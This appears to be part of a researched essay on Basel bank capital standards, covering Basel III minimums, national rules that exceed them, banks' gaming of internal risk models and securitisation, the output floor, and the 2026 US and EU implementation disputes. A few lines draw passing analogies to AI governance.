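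Basel II was meant to match capital more closely to risk. It let large banks estimate the risk of their own loans, as a 1996 amendment had already let them do for their trading.

Basel III reversed part of this after the 2008 crisis. It raised the minimum for common equity from an effective 2% of risk-weighted assets to 4.5% and added a 2.5% buffer, also of common equity. A bank may draw on the buffer but then faces limits on dividends and other payouts. Supervisors can add up to 2.5% more during a lending boom. The largest banks, whose failure would threaten the world's financial system, face a surcharge, which Esho and colleagues give as up to 2.5%.

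Under the first two Basel accords, a bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets needed $8 billion of capital, of which as little as $2 billion could be common equity. Under Basel III, it needs $10.5 billion to pay dividends freely, including $7 billion of common equity. A giant bank of the same risk-weighted size with a 2.5% surcharge needs $13 billion, including $9.5 billion of common equity. For the giant bank, the total requirement has risen by about 60%, and the minimum for common equity, which absorbs losses most reliably, has nearly quintupled.

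The leverage ratio is a second floor, which does not use risk weights. A bank's Tier 1 capital must be at least 3% of the total of its assets and certain off-balance-sheet commitments. For the $100 million mortgage book described earlier, the leverage ratio requires $3 million of Tier 1 capital, even if the bank's own model has cut the risk-based requirement to $1.6 million. In 2017 the Committee added the output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce the requirement, but some members have not yet applied it.

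Banks now hold well over the minimum. *Basileia III* (Alves, 2026) reports from the Committee's latest monitoring exercise that large banks had an average common equity ratio of 13.9% at the end of 2025. The ratio would be 13.6% if the final Basel III rules, due to apply in full by 2028, were already in force. *Basel III capital hit on G-Sibs jumps sixfold in H2 2025* (Mok, 2026) reports that those rules would raise the Tier 1 capital requirement for the very largest banks by 1.8%, so a bank that has to hold $100 billion would need another $1.8 billion. Most of the increase Basel III was designed to produce has already happened.

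The 13.9% can't be compared directly with the 11.2% of 1996, because the earlier figure also included weaker forms of capital and risk weights have since changed. Esho and colleagues show that the average risk weight at 21 of the largest banks has fallen steadily since 1994. Over the same period, the ratio of these banks' total assets to their capital rose sharply until the crisis, then dropped abruptly. Bank capital as a share of all assets has declined over the past 180 years, with a small recovery since 2008. By this measure, which ignores risk weights, the first two accords did not stop large banks from becoming more indebted.

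### States that went beyond the floor

Walter found that 32 of 98 countries required more total capital than the Basel minimum in 1999, and 53 of 132 did in 2010. Countries that exceeded the minimum generally continued to, and almost none reported a requirement below it. These figures describe the rules on paper under Basel I and II. Several governments also announced stricter rules than Basel III.

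| State | Stricter rule announced by 2014 | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Total capital of 19% for UBS and Credit Suisse, against 10.5% under Basel III | Leverage ratio no higher than the Basel minimum; smallest banks exempt from the stricter capital rules |
| United States | Leverage ratio of 5% for the largest banking groups, against 3% | Accounting rules that made assets look smaller |
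| United Kingdom | Common equity of 10% for ring-fenced retail banks, against 7% | Leverage ratio no higher than the Basel minimum |
| China | Common equity of 5%, against 4.5%, and a further 1% for the biggest banks | Deadline pushed back to the end of 2018 |

The last column matters because a lenient calculation can make a high minimum weaker than it looks. The largest American banks had an average leverage ratio of 6.57% at the end of 2013 under American accounting rules, but 4.62% under the rules used in Europe. For Goldman Sachs, a 5% minimum might have amounted to only 2.65% in European terms, below the Basel floor. American regulators proposed a change to the calculation in April 2014. Britain's leverage minimum has since risen to 3.25%, but the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* notes that the calculation leaves out reserves at the central bank. A bank that keeps more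 than about 8% of its assets in such reserves needs less capital under that minimum than under a 3% minimum that counts all assets.

Walter considers several explanations for strict national rules, including that they are partly for show. The countries furthest above the floor tend to be poor ones, where banks can more easily hide bad loans. Indonesian banks reported average capital ratios of about 20% from 2000, against about 12% in the United States, although few would have thought the Indonesian banks safer. A high requirement can also be a sensible precaution where supervision is weak or the government could not afford a rescue. Both explanations fit the poorer countries, and the second also fits Switzerland, whose banks are huge relative to the state's budget.

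Strict rules may also benefit the banks, as in Haufler and Maier's model, where strictness signals quality. Swiss banks manage the savings of wealthy foreigners, who value safety. The Swiss industry told the Committee's reviewers that it was broadly content with its regulator, and small Swiss banks hold more capital than required. But the industry showed little support for a tougher leverage ratio, which suggests that the banks valued a reputation for safety more than the capital behind it.

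Public anger after the crisis explains less than it seems to. Swiss voters backed a modest referendum on executive pay in 2013, but the country held none on banks between 2008 and 2014. In the United States, small banks supported stricter rules for their largest competitors, which helped regulators pass the 5% leverage ratio. A Senate bill to set a minimum of 8% or more for large banks stalled.

Some regulators had wanted tougher rules than other Basel members would accept. Senior British officials made this clear during the Basel III negotiations, and Britain then adopted some of those rules alone. Because countries can exceed the floor, a government in this position can sign a compromise without being limited to what its most reluctant partner will accept.

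Switzerland has continued to tighten its capital rules since Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023 and UBS took it over. In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS back its stakes in foreign subsidiaries entirely with capital at the parent bank, a plan UBS opposed. The proposal is meant to prevent a form of double counting. Esho and colleagues give the example of a parent bank that has $20 of equity and puts $10 into a subsidiary. The two balance sheets show a total of $30 of equity, but only $20 exists, and if the subsidiary loses its $10, the parent loses $10 as well. Requiring the parent to deduct its full stake from its own capital means the $10 is counted only once.

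Other states have relaxed their stricter rules. Singapore required banks to hold 12% capital in 1992, all of it Tier 1, then halved its Tier 1 minimum between 1998 and 2007 after local banks complained about their returns. The United States has loosened its stricter leverage ratio. That change and wider ones proposed in 2026 would together cut the common equity that the largest American banks need by about 4.8%, or $42.1 billion, according to Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework*. Stricter national rules also cause friction with other members. Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues (2026), in *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, write that uneven application of Basel III has fuelled a sense of unfairness that is now central to debates about competitiveness.

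### Countries outside the Committee

The Basel Committee wrote the 1988 accord for the international banks of about a dozen rich countries. By 1999 around 100 countries had adopted it, although nothing obliged countries outside the Committee to do so. After the Asian financial crises of the late 1990s, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank promoted the Basel standards through their reviews of national financial systems. Investors could also compare banks more easily if they all reported the same ratio.

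A country can adopt the Basel minimum long before its banks meet it, as China did. It wrote the 8% minimum into law in 1995, when most of its banking system was insolvent. Eight years later, banks that met the minimum held only 0.6% of the system's assets. The government then put new capital into the large state banks, removed their bad loans and set up a dedicated regulator. By the end of 2008, banks that met the minimum officially held 99.9% of assets, though doubts remained about the quality of the loans. China joined the Basel Committee the following year.

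The Basel floor had little effect on Chinese banks in its first decade in law. It helped later because reformers in the government could cite an external benchmark when they confronted the banks and the local officials who borrowed from them. An AI floor that many countries copied into law might also have little effect until a government had its own reasons to enforce it.

### Design or crisis?

Both big increases followed a crisis. The debt crisis of the early 1980s led to the first accord, and the crash of 2008 led to Basel III. In the calm years between, the Committee's main reform let banks measure their own risks. Esho and colleagues describe this as a regulatory cycle, in which rules tighten while memories of bank failures are fresh and then come under pressure as bank lobbying grows more effective. In *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, Verdier (2013) calls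 the 1988 accord a rare case of states acting together to raise safety standards, and notes that it became much weaker over time. The accord had no mechanism that forced the minimum up when banks took on more risk.

The 2008 crisis therefore explains most of the increase in capital since then, but a crisis alone would probably not have raised standards in so many countries. The 1930s banking collapse was at least as severe, and governments responded separately. The United States passed a sweeping banking law in 1933 that had no foreign equivalent. After 2008, regulators already had the Basel Committee, a shared definition of capital and a ratio that more than 100 countries used. They agreed on new minimums within two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and countries whose banks had not caused the crisis, such as China, adopted them too.

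Because the 8% minimum is easy to see and would be embarrassing to lower, no government has persuaded the Committee to cut it. Standards have fallen instead through looser measurement of risk and weaker national rules above the minimum, which attract less notice abroad.

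## How did banks get round the Basel rules?

A bank could lower its capital requirement, without reducing its risks, by exploiting how the rules measured risk, lending in countries with lighter rules, or passing loans to firms the rules did not cover. The best evidence is for the first method, which a bank could use without going abroad and often without breaking a rule.

### One weight for good and bad loans

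Basel I had five risk weights, from 0% to 100%, and gave ordinary company loans the highest, whether the borrower was a secure multinational or a struggling builder. Suppose a bank can lend $100 million to either. The multinational pays $1 million a year more than the money costs the bank, and almost never defaults. The builder pays $3 million more, but the bank expects to lose $1 million of that to defaults, which leaves $2 million. Each loan needs $8 million of capital, so the bank's capital ratio looks the same whichever it chooses, but it earns 12.5% on that capital from the multinational and 25% from the builder.

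Jackson and colleagues named two ways banks might have weakened the 1988 accord. One was this shift toward riskier assets with the same weight. The other was to rearrange a deal so that it needed less capital, and securitisation became the best-known way to do that.

### How a securitisation worked

Securitisation turns loans into bonds that investors can buy. For example, a bank with $100 million of company loans, which need $8 million of capital, sells them to a new company whose only purpose is to own them. The new company raises the money by selling $95 million of senior notes to outside investors and $5 million of junior notes to the bank. Borrowers' repayments go to the senior noteholders first, so the junior notes absorb the first $5 million of losses.

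The loans have now left the bank's balance sheet. If the rules treat the junior notes as an ordinary asset with a weight of 100%, the bank needs capital equal to only 8% of $5 million.

| | Before the sale | After the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's holding | $100 million of loans | $5 million of junior notes |
| Capital required | $8 million | $0.4 million |
| Bank's loss if borrowers fail to repay $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
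| Bank's loss if borrowers fail to repay $7 million | $7 million | $5 million |

If the bank expects losses of about $2 million, it still expects to bear all of them, while holding a twentieth of the capital it held before. The sale protects it only if losses are far higher than expected. The $7.6 million of freed capital can support $95 million of new loans, which the bank can sell in the same way.

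Supervisors could demand capital equal to the full value of the junior notes. That would raise the capital requirement to $5 million, still $3 million less than before the sale. The deal would not be arbitrage if the bank also sold the junior notes and promised the buyers no support, because its risk would then fall along with its requirement.

Banks also sponsored conduits, separate companies that issued short-term debt to buy loans and securities. The sponsoring bank usually promised to lend to the conduit if investors stopped renewing that debt. Under the 1988 accord, banks needed no capital for a promise to lend that lasted a year or less. *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (Houston, Lin and Ma, 2012) gives conduits as an example of how banks increased their effective leverage, meaning their true debts relative to their capital.

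These deals were hard to supervise. The Basel Committee warned that securitisation splits lending into several roles, including making the loans, protecting investors against losses and investing, so the risks may be less obvious than in an ordinary loan. When the Committee set out to replace Basel I, it conceded in a text reproduced by the Reserve Bank of India that innovations such as securitisation had made the accord less effective at matching capital to a bank's true risk.

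### Banks' own estimates of risk

Under the most advanced version of Basel II, a bank estimates how likely a borrower is to default within a year, how much the borrower would owe at that point and what share of that the bank would lose. For a $10 million loan with a 1% chance of default and a 40% loss if it defaults, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.4 × $10 million, or $40,000 a year. The Committee's formula turns these estimates into a risk weight, which determines how much capital the bank needs to survive much worse years.

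A bank therefore needs less capital if it reports a lower probability of default. Supervisors have to approve each model, but a large bank may have more than 100 of them, with thousands of parameters.

Germany offers a good test of what banks did with this freedom, because supervisors there approved models one loan portfolio at a time, over several years from 2007. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Of the 1,603 banks in their sample, 45 adopted models. These banks estimated default probabilities for all their company loans, but the estimates affected capital only in portfolios that supervisors had already approved. In their other portfolios the standard weights still applied, so the banks had nothing to gain from a low estimate.

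Banks' estimates of default risk were too low only in portfolios where low estimates reduced their capital requirements. In the approved portfolios, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8%, while between 2.1% and 3.0% of the loans defaulted each year. In the portfolios awaiting approval, they reported an average of 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised capital requirements for the approved loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

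To rule out the possibility that the approved portfolios contained different companies, the study compared estimates for the same company in the same year, when one bank had the company's loan in an approved portfolio and another did not. The estimates that counted toward capital were 22% to 29% lower, which cut the capital requirement by roughly 12.5% to 17.5%. An unexpected recession cannot explain the pattern either, because the shortfall persisted through the recovery. The banks also seem to have known about the risk, because they charged an average interest rate of about 8.8% on the loans in approved portfolios, which they reported as safer, and 7.9% on the others.

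Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. Banks did not lower their default estimates for existing loans when a portfolio won approval. The problem was worse in new lending. Among loans under approved models, estimates fell further short of actual defaults for loans made in the year after the 2007 reform than for loans made in the year before. The shortfall was 0.8 percentage points larger in 2009 and about one point larger in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Because this can happen without anyone at the bank falsifying a number, it would also be hard to catch in safety tests that AI developers run on their own models.

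The reform also favoured the largest banks, because only they could afford the new systems. Banks that adopted models increased their lending by about 9% relative to those that did not.

### Was this only a German problem?

Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, found a similar effect in a sample of 115 banks from 21 rich countries between 2004 and 2010. After a bank won approval for its models, its risk-weighted assets fell on average from 51.5% to 48.6% of total assets. This raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57% to 11.21% without any new capital.

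A fall in risk weights does not prove gaming, because banks may have moved into safer loans, measured risk more accurately or made honest mistakes. The Committee had also intended models to lower requirements somewhat. Mariathasan and Merrouche therefore looked at where the fall was largest, and found it concentrated in banks with little capital, which had the most to gain. It was also larger where external auditing was weaker and where supervisors had many model-using banks to watch. Among banks that later failed or needed a rescue, those without approved models reported rising risk beforehand, as one would expect, while weakly capitalised banks with approved models reported falling risk.

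The evidence is indirect, and the average effect was no longer statistically significant in a test that allowed for changes in the types of loans banks held. Few banks reported such detail, so this test had only 148 observations, and the effect still appeared among weakly capitalised banks. Safer lending may explain some of the fall, but it does not easily explain why weak supervision made the fall larger.

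American data allow a more direct comparison, because several banks often share one large loan and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's default risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than others for the same loan. Their estimates of default probability were lower by up to one percentage point, enough to raise the Tier 1 capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by as much as a third. The gap was larger for big loans, riskier borrowers and private companies, about which outsiders know less.

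Banks with less capital reported lower risk even after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so a fixed tendency toward optimism cannot explain the link. These banks' estimates also explained less of the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the estimates left out things the lenders knew. Some of the banks were still in a trial run in which the models did not yet set their capital requirements, although they had reason to prepare for when the models would.

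Other American evidence is less damning. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large banks disagreed widely about the risk of the same loans, but only a few set default probabilities consistently high or low. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from ordinary uncertainty about borrowers, and some of it from bias at a few banks.

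### Thirty-two banks and one portfolio

The Basel Committee published its own comparison in *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), a report on credit risk. It gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions the same list of borrowers (46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies). Each bank reported its estimates for the borrowers to which it had real exposure. The Committee specified the same type of loan for most of them, so that differences in the results would come from the banks' methods and their supervisors' rules.

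The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, but they disagreed about how risky those borrowers were, and especially about how much a bank would lose in a default. For many government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates spanned 25 to 35 percentage points.

To estimate the effect on capital, the Committee assumed that every bank reported a capital ratio of 10%, then replaced each bank's risk weights for this kind of lending with the group's median. The ratios of 22 banks moved by less than one percentage point. The largest fall took one bank's ratio to 7.8%, equivalent to a rise of about 28% in its risk-weighted assets, and the largest rise took another's to 11.8%. Only two banks' ratios fell by more than a point, so most of the outliers had been more cautious than their peers.

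This looks milder than the German result, but the two studies used different benchmarks. The Committee compared banks with one another, so if most of them had lowered their estimates too far, the median would also have been too low and the exercise would not have revealed the problem. Behn and colleagues compared estimates with how borrowers later performed. The Committee's list also consisted mainly of borrowers that rarely default, which left banks with little data and much room for judgement. During visits to 12 of the banks, officials found that some had adjusted their estimates to make up for missing data.

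The same report looked at more than 100 banks' actual portfolios and attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in their risk weights to differences in the assets they held. So most of the variation was of the kind Basel II was meant to produce.

### The case for internal models

Crude weights have drawbacks too. In the earlier example, Basel I made lending to the struggling builder twice as profitable as lending to the multinational. Suppose the bank instead models the risks honestly and gives the multinational a weight of 50% and the builder 150%. It then needs $4 million of capital for the multinational's loan and $12 million for the builder's. It earns 25% on that capital from the multinational and about 17% from the builder, so it now has a reason to prefer the safer borrower.

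When a common risk weight is wrong, it also pushes every bank in the same direction. Behn and colleagues cite the economist Viral Acharya, who argued that low risk weights drew so much money into securities backed by home loans that these securities became a danger to the whole financial system. The Basel Committee said in 2013 that some variety in how banks manage risk is desirable because it keeps them from all moving together. It also wanted to reward banks for improving their risk management.

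The studies of gaming support part of this case. The German models that won approval predicted which borrowers would default better than the others did, even though their estimates were too low overall. In the Committee's exercise, too, banks agreed much more closely on the ranking of risks than on their levels. A regulator could therefore use the models' information about relative risk while limiting how far they reduce the total. But Behn and colleagues argue that their results support simpler rules with less discretion, because a supervisor can enforce those more easily.

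### The output floor

By the mid-2010s many regulators had lost patience with models. An analysis on the economics site VoxEU showed that average risk weights at Europe's 50 largest banking groups fell significantly between 2008 and 2014, while credit risk was rising in most countries. In March 2016 the Committee proposed to stop banks using models for some kinds of lending, including loans to financial institutions. Thomas Hoenig of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, an American bank regulator, said the model-based approach was "usually gamed pretty easily", according to *Basel plans modelling curb for billions in credit RWAs*.

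The Committee kept models in the end but added the output floor. A bank now calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and again with the standard weights, then uses whichever is larger, the model result or 72.5% of the standard one:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (0.725 × standard result)

For a bank with standard risk-weighted assets of $100 billion, the floor is $72.5 billion.

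| Model result | Risk-weighted assets after the floor | Capital at 8% without the floor | Capital at 8% with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 billion | $90 billion | $7.2 billion | $7.2 billion |
| $75 billion | $75 billion | $6.0 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $60 billion | $72.5 billion | $4.8 billion | $5.8 billion |
| $40 billion | $72.5 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.8 billion |

If the bank's model gives risk-weighted assets of $60 billion, the floor raises its minimum capital by $1 billion, or about 21%. A bank with $6 billion of capital would see its capital ratio fall from 10% to about 8.3%, with the same loans and the same capital. Once the floor applies, the bank gains nothing by lowering the model's result further, say to $40 billion.

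The output floor does little about moderate gaming. Suppose that, without gaming, a bank's model would give $90 billion, and the bank lowers this by 15%, which is within the range that Behn and colleagues found for loans to the same company. The floor has no effect on the resulting $76.5 billion. It affects banks whose models give extremely low figures, including some whose loans really are that safe.

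For those banks, the old distortion partly returns. Suppose a bank whose capital requirement is already set by the floor wants to lend $100 million to a very safe company. Its model gives the loan a weight of 20%, while the standard calculation gives 100%. Under the model alone, the bank would need $1.6 million of capital. Under the floor, the loan adds $72.5 million to risk-weighted assets and the bank needs $5.8 million, the same as for a loan to a much weaker company with the same standard weight. The 72.5% figure is a compromise, since a higher floor would stop more gaming but penalise more safe loans.

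Regulators had already put a floor under models when banks moved to Basel II, limiting how far requirements could fall below those of Basel I. According to the Committee's report, several jurisdictions had dropped this limit by 2012. The others set it anywhere from 80% to 100% of the old requirement and calculated it in different ways. It constrained 16 of the 102 banks in the Committee's data, increasing their risk-weighted assets by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 80%. Such a floor makes banks easier to compare only if countries apply it in the same way.

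### Lending where rules are lighter

Banks also respond to differences in rules between countries. Houston and colleagues tracked the foreign lending and investments of banks from 26 mostly rich countries in 120 others between 1996 and 2007, and matched them with surveys of bank regulation. These holdings grew faster when the bank's home country was strict and the receiving country was lenient. Growth averaged 2.9% a year and, other things equal, was about 2.25 percentage points higher in the country with the fewest limits on what banks may do than in the country with the most. Strict capital rules, strong auditing and independent supervisors also tended to slow the inflow. Among 301 large banks, those from stricter countries were more likely to open a branch or subsidiary in a country with lighter rules.

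However, light rules attracted much more money to advanced economies, and to countries with strong property rights and legal protection for lenders, than to other countries. Banks want light regulation, but they also want courts that will make borrowers repay. This limits the race to the bottom, because a poor country with weak courts gains little by deregulating. It also means that rich, well-run countries have the most to gain from undercutting other countries' rules.

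The study controlled for growth prospects and lasting differences between countries, but it could not fully rule out that governments had changed their rules in response to the money. Lending abroad also does not always mean that a bank has escaped capital requirements. Where supervisors assess a banking group as a whole, as the Committee has recommended since 1978, loans made by a foreign subsidiary count toward the group's requirement.

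The money may have made the receiving countries safer. Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada (2023), in *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk*, examined 86 countries between 1995 and 2018. They measured how much extra capital a country's banks would need in a crisis to keep capital at 8% of assets. Inflows from foreign banks were associated with a smaller shortfall, especially when the money came from countries with stricter oversight. Local banks also became more profitable and efficient, and the quality of their assets improved. Karolyi and colleagues suggest that banks from strict countries monitor borrowers more closely or encourage better risk management.

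*Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions* (Karolyi and Taboada, 2015), an earlier study of 916 cross-border takeovers, also found that buyers tended to come from countries with stronger regulation than their targets did. But Karolyi and Taboada wrote in LSE Business Review (2016) that buyers from strict countries did not necessarily choose the weakest regulators. Share prices rose more when the buyer's home rules were stricter, and the researchers took this as a sign that such deals are mostly benign. That interpretation is open to doubt because shareholders can also gain from extra risk if taxpayers would bear part of the losses.

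The two sets of findings are compatible. Banks seem to favour lighter rules, but a bank may keep the habits of a strict home country when it lends abroad. The 2023 study measured risk only in the receiving country, so it does not show whether the lending bank or the system as a whole became safer.

### Lending outside the banks

The Basel standards apply to banks, but a company can also borrow from an investment fund, an insurer or a finance company. A bank may arrange a loan for a fee and then sell nearly all of the loan to such investors. According to Naked Capitalism's *From Credit Risk to Pipeline Risk* (2017), banks that arranged large shared loans kept about 5% of a term loan on average.

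On a $100 million loan with a risk weight of 100%, a bank that keeps 5% needs $0.4 million of capital instead of $8 million. The securitisation saved the same amount, but here the bank bears 5% of every loss rather than all of the first losses. If borrowers fail to repay $2 million, it loses only $100,000. The bank has mostly swapped the risk of default for the risk that it cannot find buyers for the loan on the terms it promised, which is the "pipeline risk" of the title.

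The bank has therefore reduced its own risk along with its capital. Any arbitrage happens in the financial system as a whole, where the same loan now has less capital behind it. Whether this is dangerous depends on who holds the loan. A fund whose investors cannot withdraw at short notice may absorb losses more safely than a bank that relies on depositors. But if the fund has borrowed heavily from banks, some of the risk returns to them.

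Capital rules give banks an added reason to sell loans, but the 5% figure does not show that the rules caused the shift, since banks also sell loans to earn fees and investors buy them for the interest. If shareholders expect a return of 10% and depositors accept 3%, each dollar of capital costs a bank seven cents a year more than a dollar of deposits. A capital requirement of 8% then adds $560,000 a year to the cost of a $100 million loan, and Basel III's 10.5% adds $735,000. The true cost is probably lower, because shareholders in a safer bank should accept a lower return. A fund has no such requirement, although its investors may demand a higher return than depositors do.

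A higher capital floor for banks can push some lending outside bank supervisors' authority. Supervisors can make a bank hold capital against a conduit it supports, but the Basel standards give them no power over an independent fund that lends its investors' money.

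## What happens when a large member departs from the standard?

A government can itself weaken a floor by writing the agreed standard into national law late, in part or not at all. For example, members of the Basel Committee were to apply the final part of the Basel III banking standard from 1 January 2023. The United States was still finishing its version in December 2026, and the EU had changed its own rules three times in response.

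The package limits banks' use of internal models, sets a standard charge for operational risk (losses from fraud, mistakes and failed systems), and includes the output floor. Its most contested part, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), covers banks' trading.

### The trading rules

Market risk is the danger that the shares, bonds and derivatives a bank holds for trading will fall in value. Banks had too little capital against it in 2008. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes how the Basel Committee adopted new rules in January 2016, found technical problems with their calibration, and published a final version in January 2019. Members first promised to apply the rules from January 2022, then postponed this by a year because of the pandemic.

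The older rules rely on value-at-risk, a loss that a bank should exceed on only a small share of days. Suppose that over 100 days a bank's five worst losses are $12 million, $15 million, $20 million, $50 million and $103 million, and its sixth worst is $10 million. At the 95% level, its value-at-risk is about $10 million. The FRTB uses expected shortfall instead, which is the average of the worst losses, here $40 million. If the worst day had cost $203 million, value-at-risk would be the same, but expected shortfall would rise to $60 million. (The real rules use stricter percentages.)

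Banks can still use internal models under the FRTB, but each trading desk must pass a test that compares its risk model with the bank's pricing models. If a desk fails, the bank must use the standard calculation for it. A bank also needs enough real market prices for a risk before it can model that risk in the ordinary way.

### The American proposals

In July 2023 the three federal bank regulators proposed to apply the package to banks with more than $100 billion in assets. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking regulators propose new capital requirements* (2023), they planned to phase it in over three years from July 2025. The regulators estimated that the affected banks would need 16% more capital. Part of the increase came from requirements stricter than the Basel standard. *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise, lists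 higher risk weights than Basel's for mortgages and consumer loans, and a rule on securities lending that no other major jurisdiction had adopted.

The industry fought the proposal. Greg Baer of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, told Congress in January 2024 that the increase would apply to banks in the United States "and only the United States". Baer (2024) cited a private estimate that the very largest banks would need 30% more capital once a related change to their surcharge was included. His better argument was that the proposal ignored its overlap with existing rules. The Federal Reserve already simulates a severe crisis each year and makes large banks hold capital against the trading losses it projects, so the new rules would have made them hold capital twice against some of the same risk.

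In September 2024, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr discussed a softer version, with a 9% increase for the largest banks. Regulators never adopted this version either. On 19 March 2026 they withdrew the 2023 proposal and published a replacement, along with separate changes to the surcharge. Debevoise reproduces the regulators' estimates for the nine largest bank holding companies.

| Changes included | Effect on the common equity these banks need |
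|---|---|
| New Basel rules alone | +1.4% |
| New Basel rules and a lower surcharge for the very largest banks | −2.4% |
| Both of these and milder stress tests | −4.8% |

The 1.4% is therefore the closest comparison with the 16% of 2023, although the 2023 figure covered more banks. The cut comes from the surcharge and the stress tests, where American rules are stricter than the international ones. If an earlier cut in the leverage ratio is included, the same banks would need 6% less Tier 1 capital. For the whole American banking system, the reduction is about $117 billion out of more than $2 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026).

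The effect varies widely around these averages. For the Basel rules alone, the regulators' figures imply a standard deviation of 8.7% across the nine banks. The regulators expect the FRTB to raise the banks' risk-weighted assets for trading by about a fifth, from $453 billion to $546 billion. Three industry associations put the rise at 30% if banks use a mix of models and the standard calculation, and at 89% if they use only the standard calculation. FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal* reports that the associations asked for further relief. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, strongly opposed much of the proposal.

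EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected to complete the final rule shortly. CFi.CN's *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, says that officials planned to finish before the end of the year and that the industry expected few changes. The Federal Reserve (2026) had already completed changes to its stress tests on 30 September.

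### What became of the output floor

Published accounts of the March proposal disagree about the output floor, which limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets. *Limited RWA gains support rethink on Fed output floor*, an analysis on the trade site Risk.net, says regulators dropped it. In the Federal Reserve's transcript, Barr describes a narrower step, rejecting the floor for market risk.

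Both descriptions are right, because market risk is the only area where the floor would have had anything to limit. The regulators' fact sheet, the Federal Reserve's *Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026), does not mention the floor, but it says regulators would drop the "advanced approaches", the rules under which the largest banks use their own models for lending and operational risk. Every bank would use standard weights for those risks, although banks would still judge for themselves which companies are safe enough for a favourable weight of 65%. Full internal models would remain only for trading.

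For trading, Barr said that the proposal would use the standard result as a cap on the capital a bank needs, rather than as a floor. He voted against the proposal, but Debevoise also lists the cap among the changes that regulators described, and notes that it applies "in certain circumstances".

The regulators' figures suggest that the missing floor would rarely matter in the United States, because market risk would make up only about 7% of the nine banks' risk-weighted assets. For example, a bank might have $7 billion of risk-weighted assets for trading under the standard calculation and $93 billion for everything else. The Basel floor would be 72.5% of the total, or $72.5 billion. Even if the bank's trading model gave zero, its total would be $93 billion, so the floor would have no effect. The floor could bind only on a bank whose trading made up more than 27.5% of the standard total. The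 cap would matter more often. If the model gave $9 billion for trading, the cap would let the bank use $7 billion instead.

*Banks slam zombie floors in Basel endgame proposal* reported a similar complaint from bankers about the 2023 proposal, which contained two capital floors that were unlikely ever to bind. Defending the 2026 version, Bowman said that its biggest departure from Basel was ending the use of internal models for lending, and that this makes American requirements higher than those foreign banks face.

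The greater danger is in other countries, many of which still let banks use their own models to measure the risk of their loans. Studies of German and American banks found the most evidence of gaming in this kind of modeling, so the floor matters more in those countries. Barr warned that rejecting the floor in the United States would encourage them to drop it too.

### The EU's response

The EU had expected that other members might fall behind. Article 461a of its main law on bank capital, the Capital Requirements Regulation, requires the European Commission to monitor how other countries apply the FRTB. If they depart from it significantly, the Commission can postpone the European version by up to two years or make targeted changes to it for up to three. The European Parliament and EU governments can object, but they do not have to vote in favour. The clause covers only the trading rules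 because, according to the Commission, banks can easily sell trading services across borders.

The Commission has used the clause three times.

| Decision | Effect on the FRTB in the EU | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Start moved from January 2025 to January 2026 | The United States had no clear date or plan |
| June 2025 | Start moved to January 2027 | Other countries had made no progress |
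| June 2026 | Start stays at January 2027, with lighter rules until the end of 2029 | The American proposal had no start date and departed from the standard |

The text of the regulation shows that the third decision softens the rules rather than delaying them. The Commission had used up its two years of postponement, so the new rules have to start in January 2027, but they start in a weaker form. The test that compares a desk's risk model with the bank's pricing models becomes a monitoring tool, and a desk that fails it can keep using its model. Two real prices are enough for a bank to treat a risk as suitable for modelling. The Commission also multiplies the main part of the standard calculation by 0.9.

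The most important change is a further multiplier, which a bank can choose to use if the new rules would still raise its requirement. For example, a bank that needs €1 billion of capital for market risk under the old rules and €1.25 billion under the new ones can apply a multiplier of 0.8, which brings the requirement back to €1 billion. A bank whose requirement falls to €0.9 billion does not need the multiplier and keeps the reduction. European banks can therefore avoid any increase in capital for market risk until the end of 2029, and some will need less than before.

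For a bank that would otherwise have needed more capital, this is close to a third postponement. But banks must still run the new calculations, and those that use the multiplier must also publish what they would need under the old rules, so investors and supervisors will be able to see how much each is saving. A bank that stops using the multiplier cannot resume using it.

The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* presents the measures as a way to keep competition fair while the EU maintains its commitment to Basel. Some evidence suggests that competition was the motive. According to the Commission, the EU applied every other part of Basel III in January 2025, although the United States had not. It made an exception only for the business where American banks were the most direct rivals.

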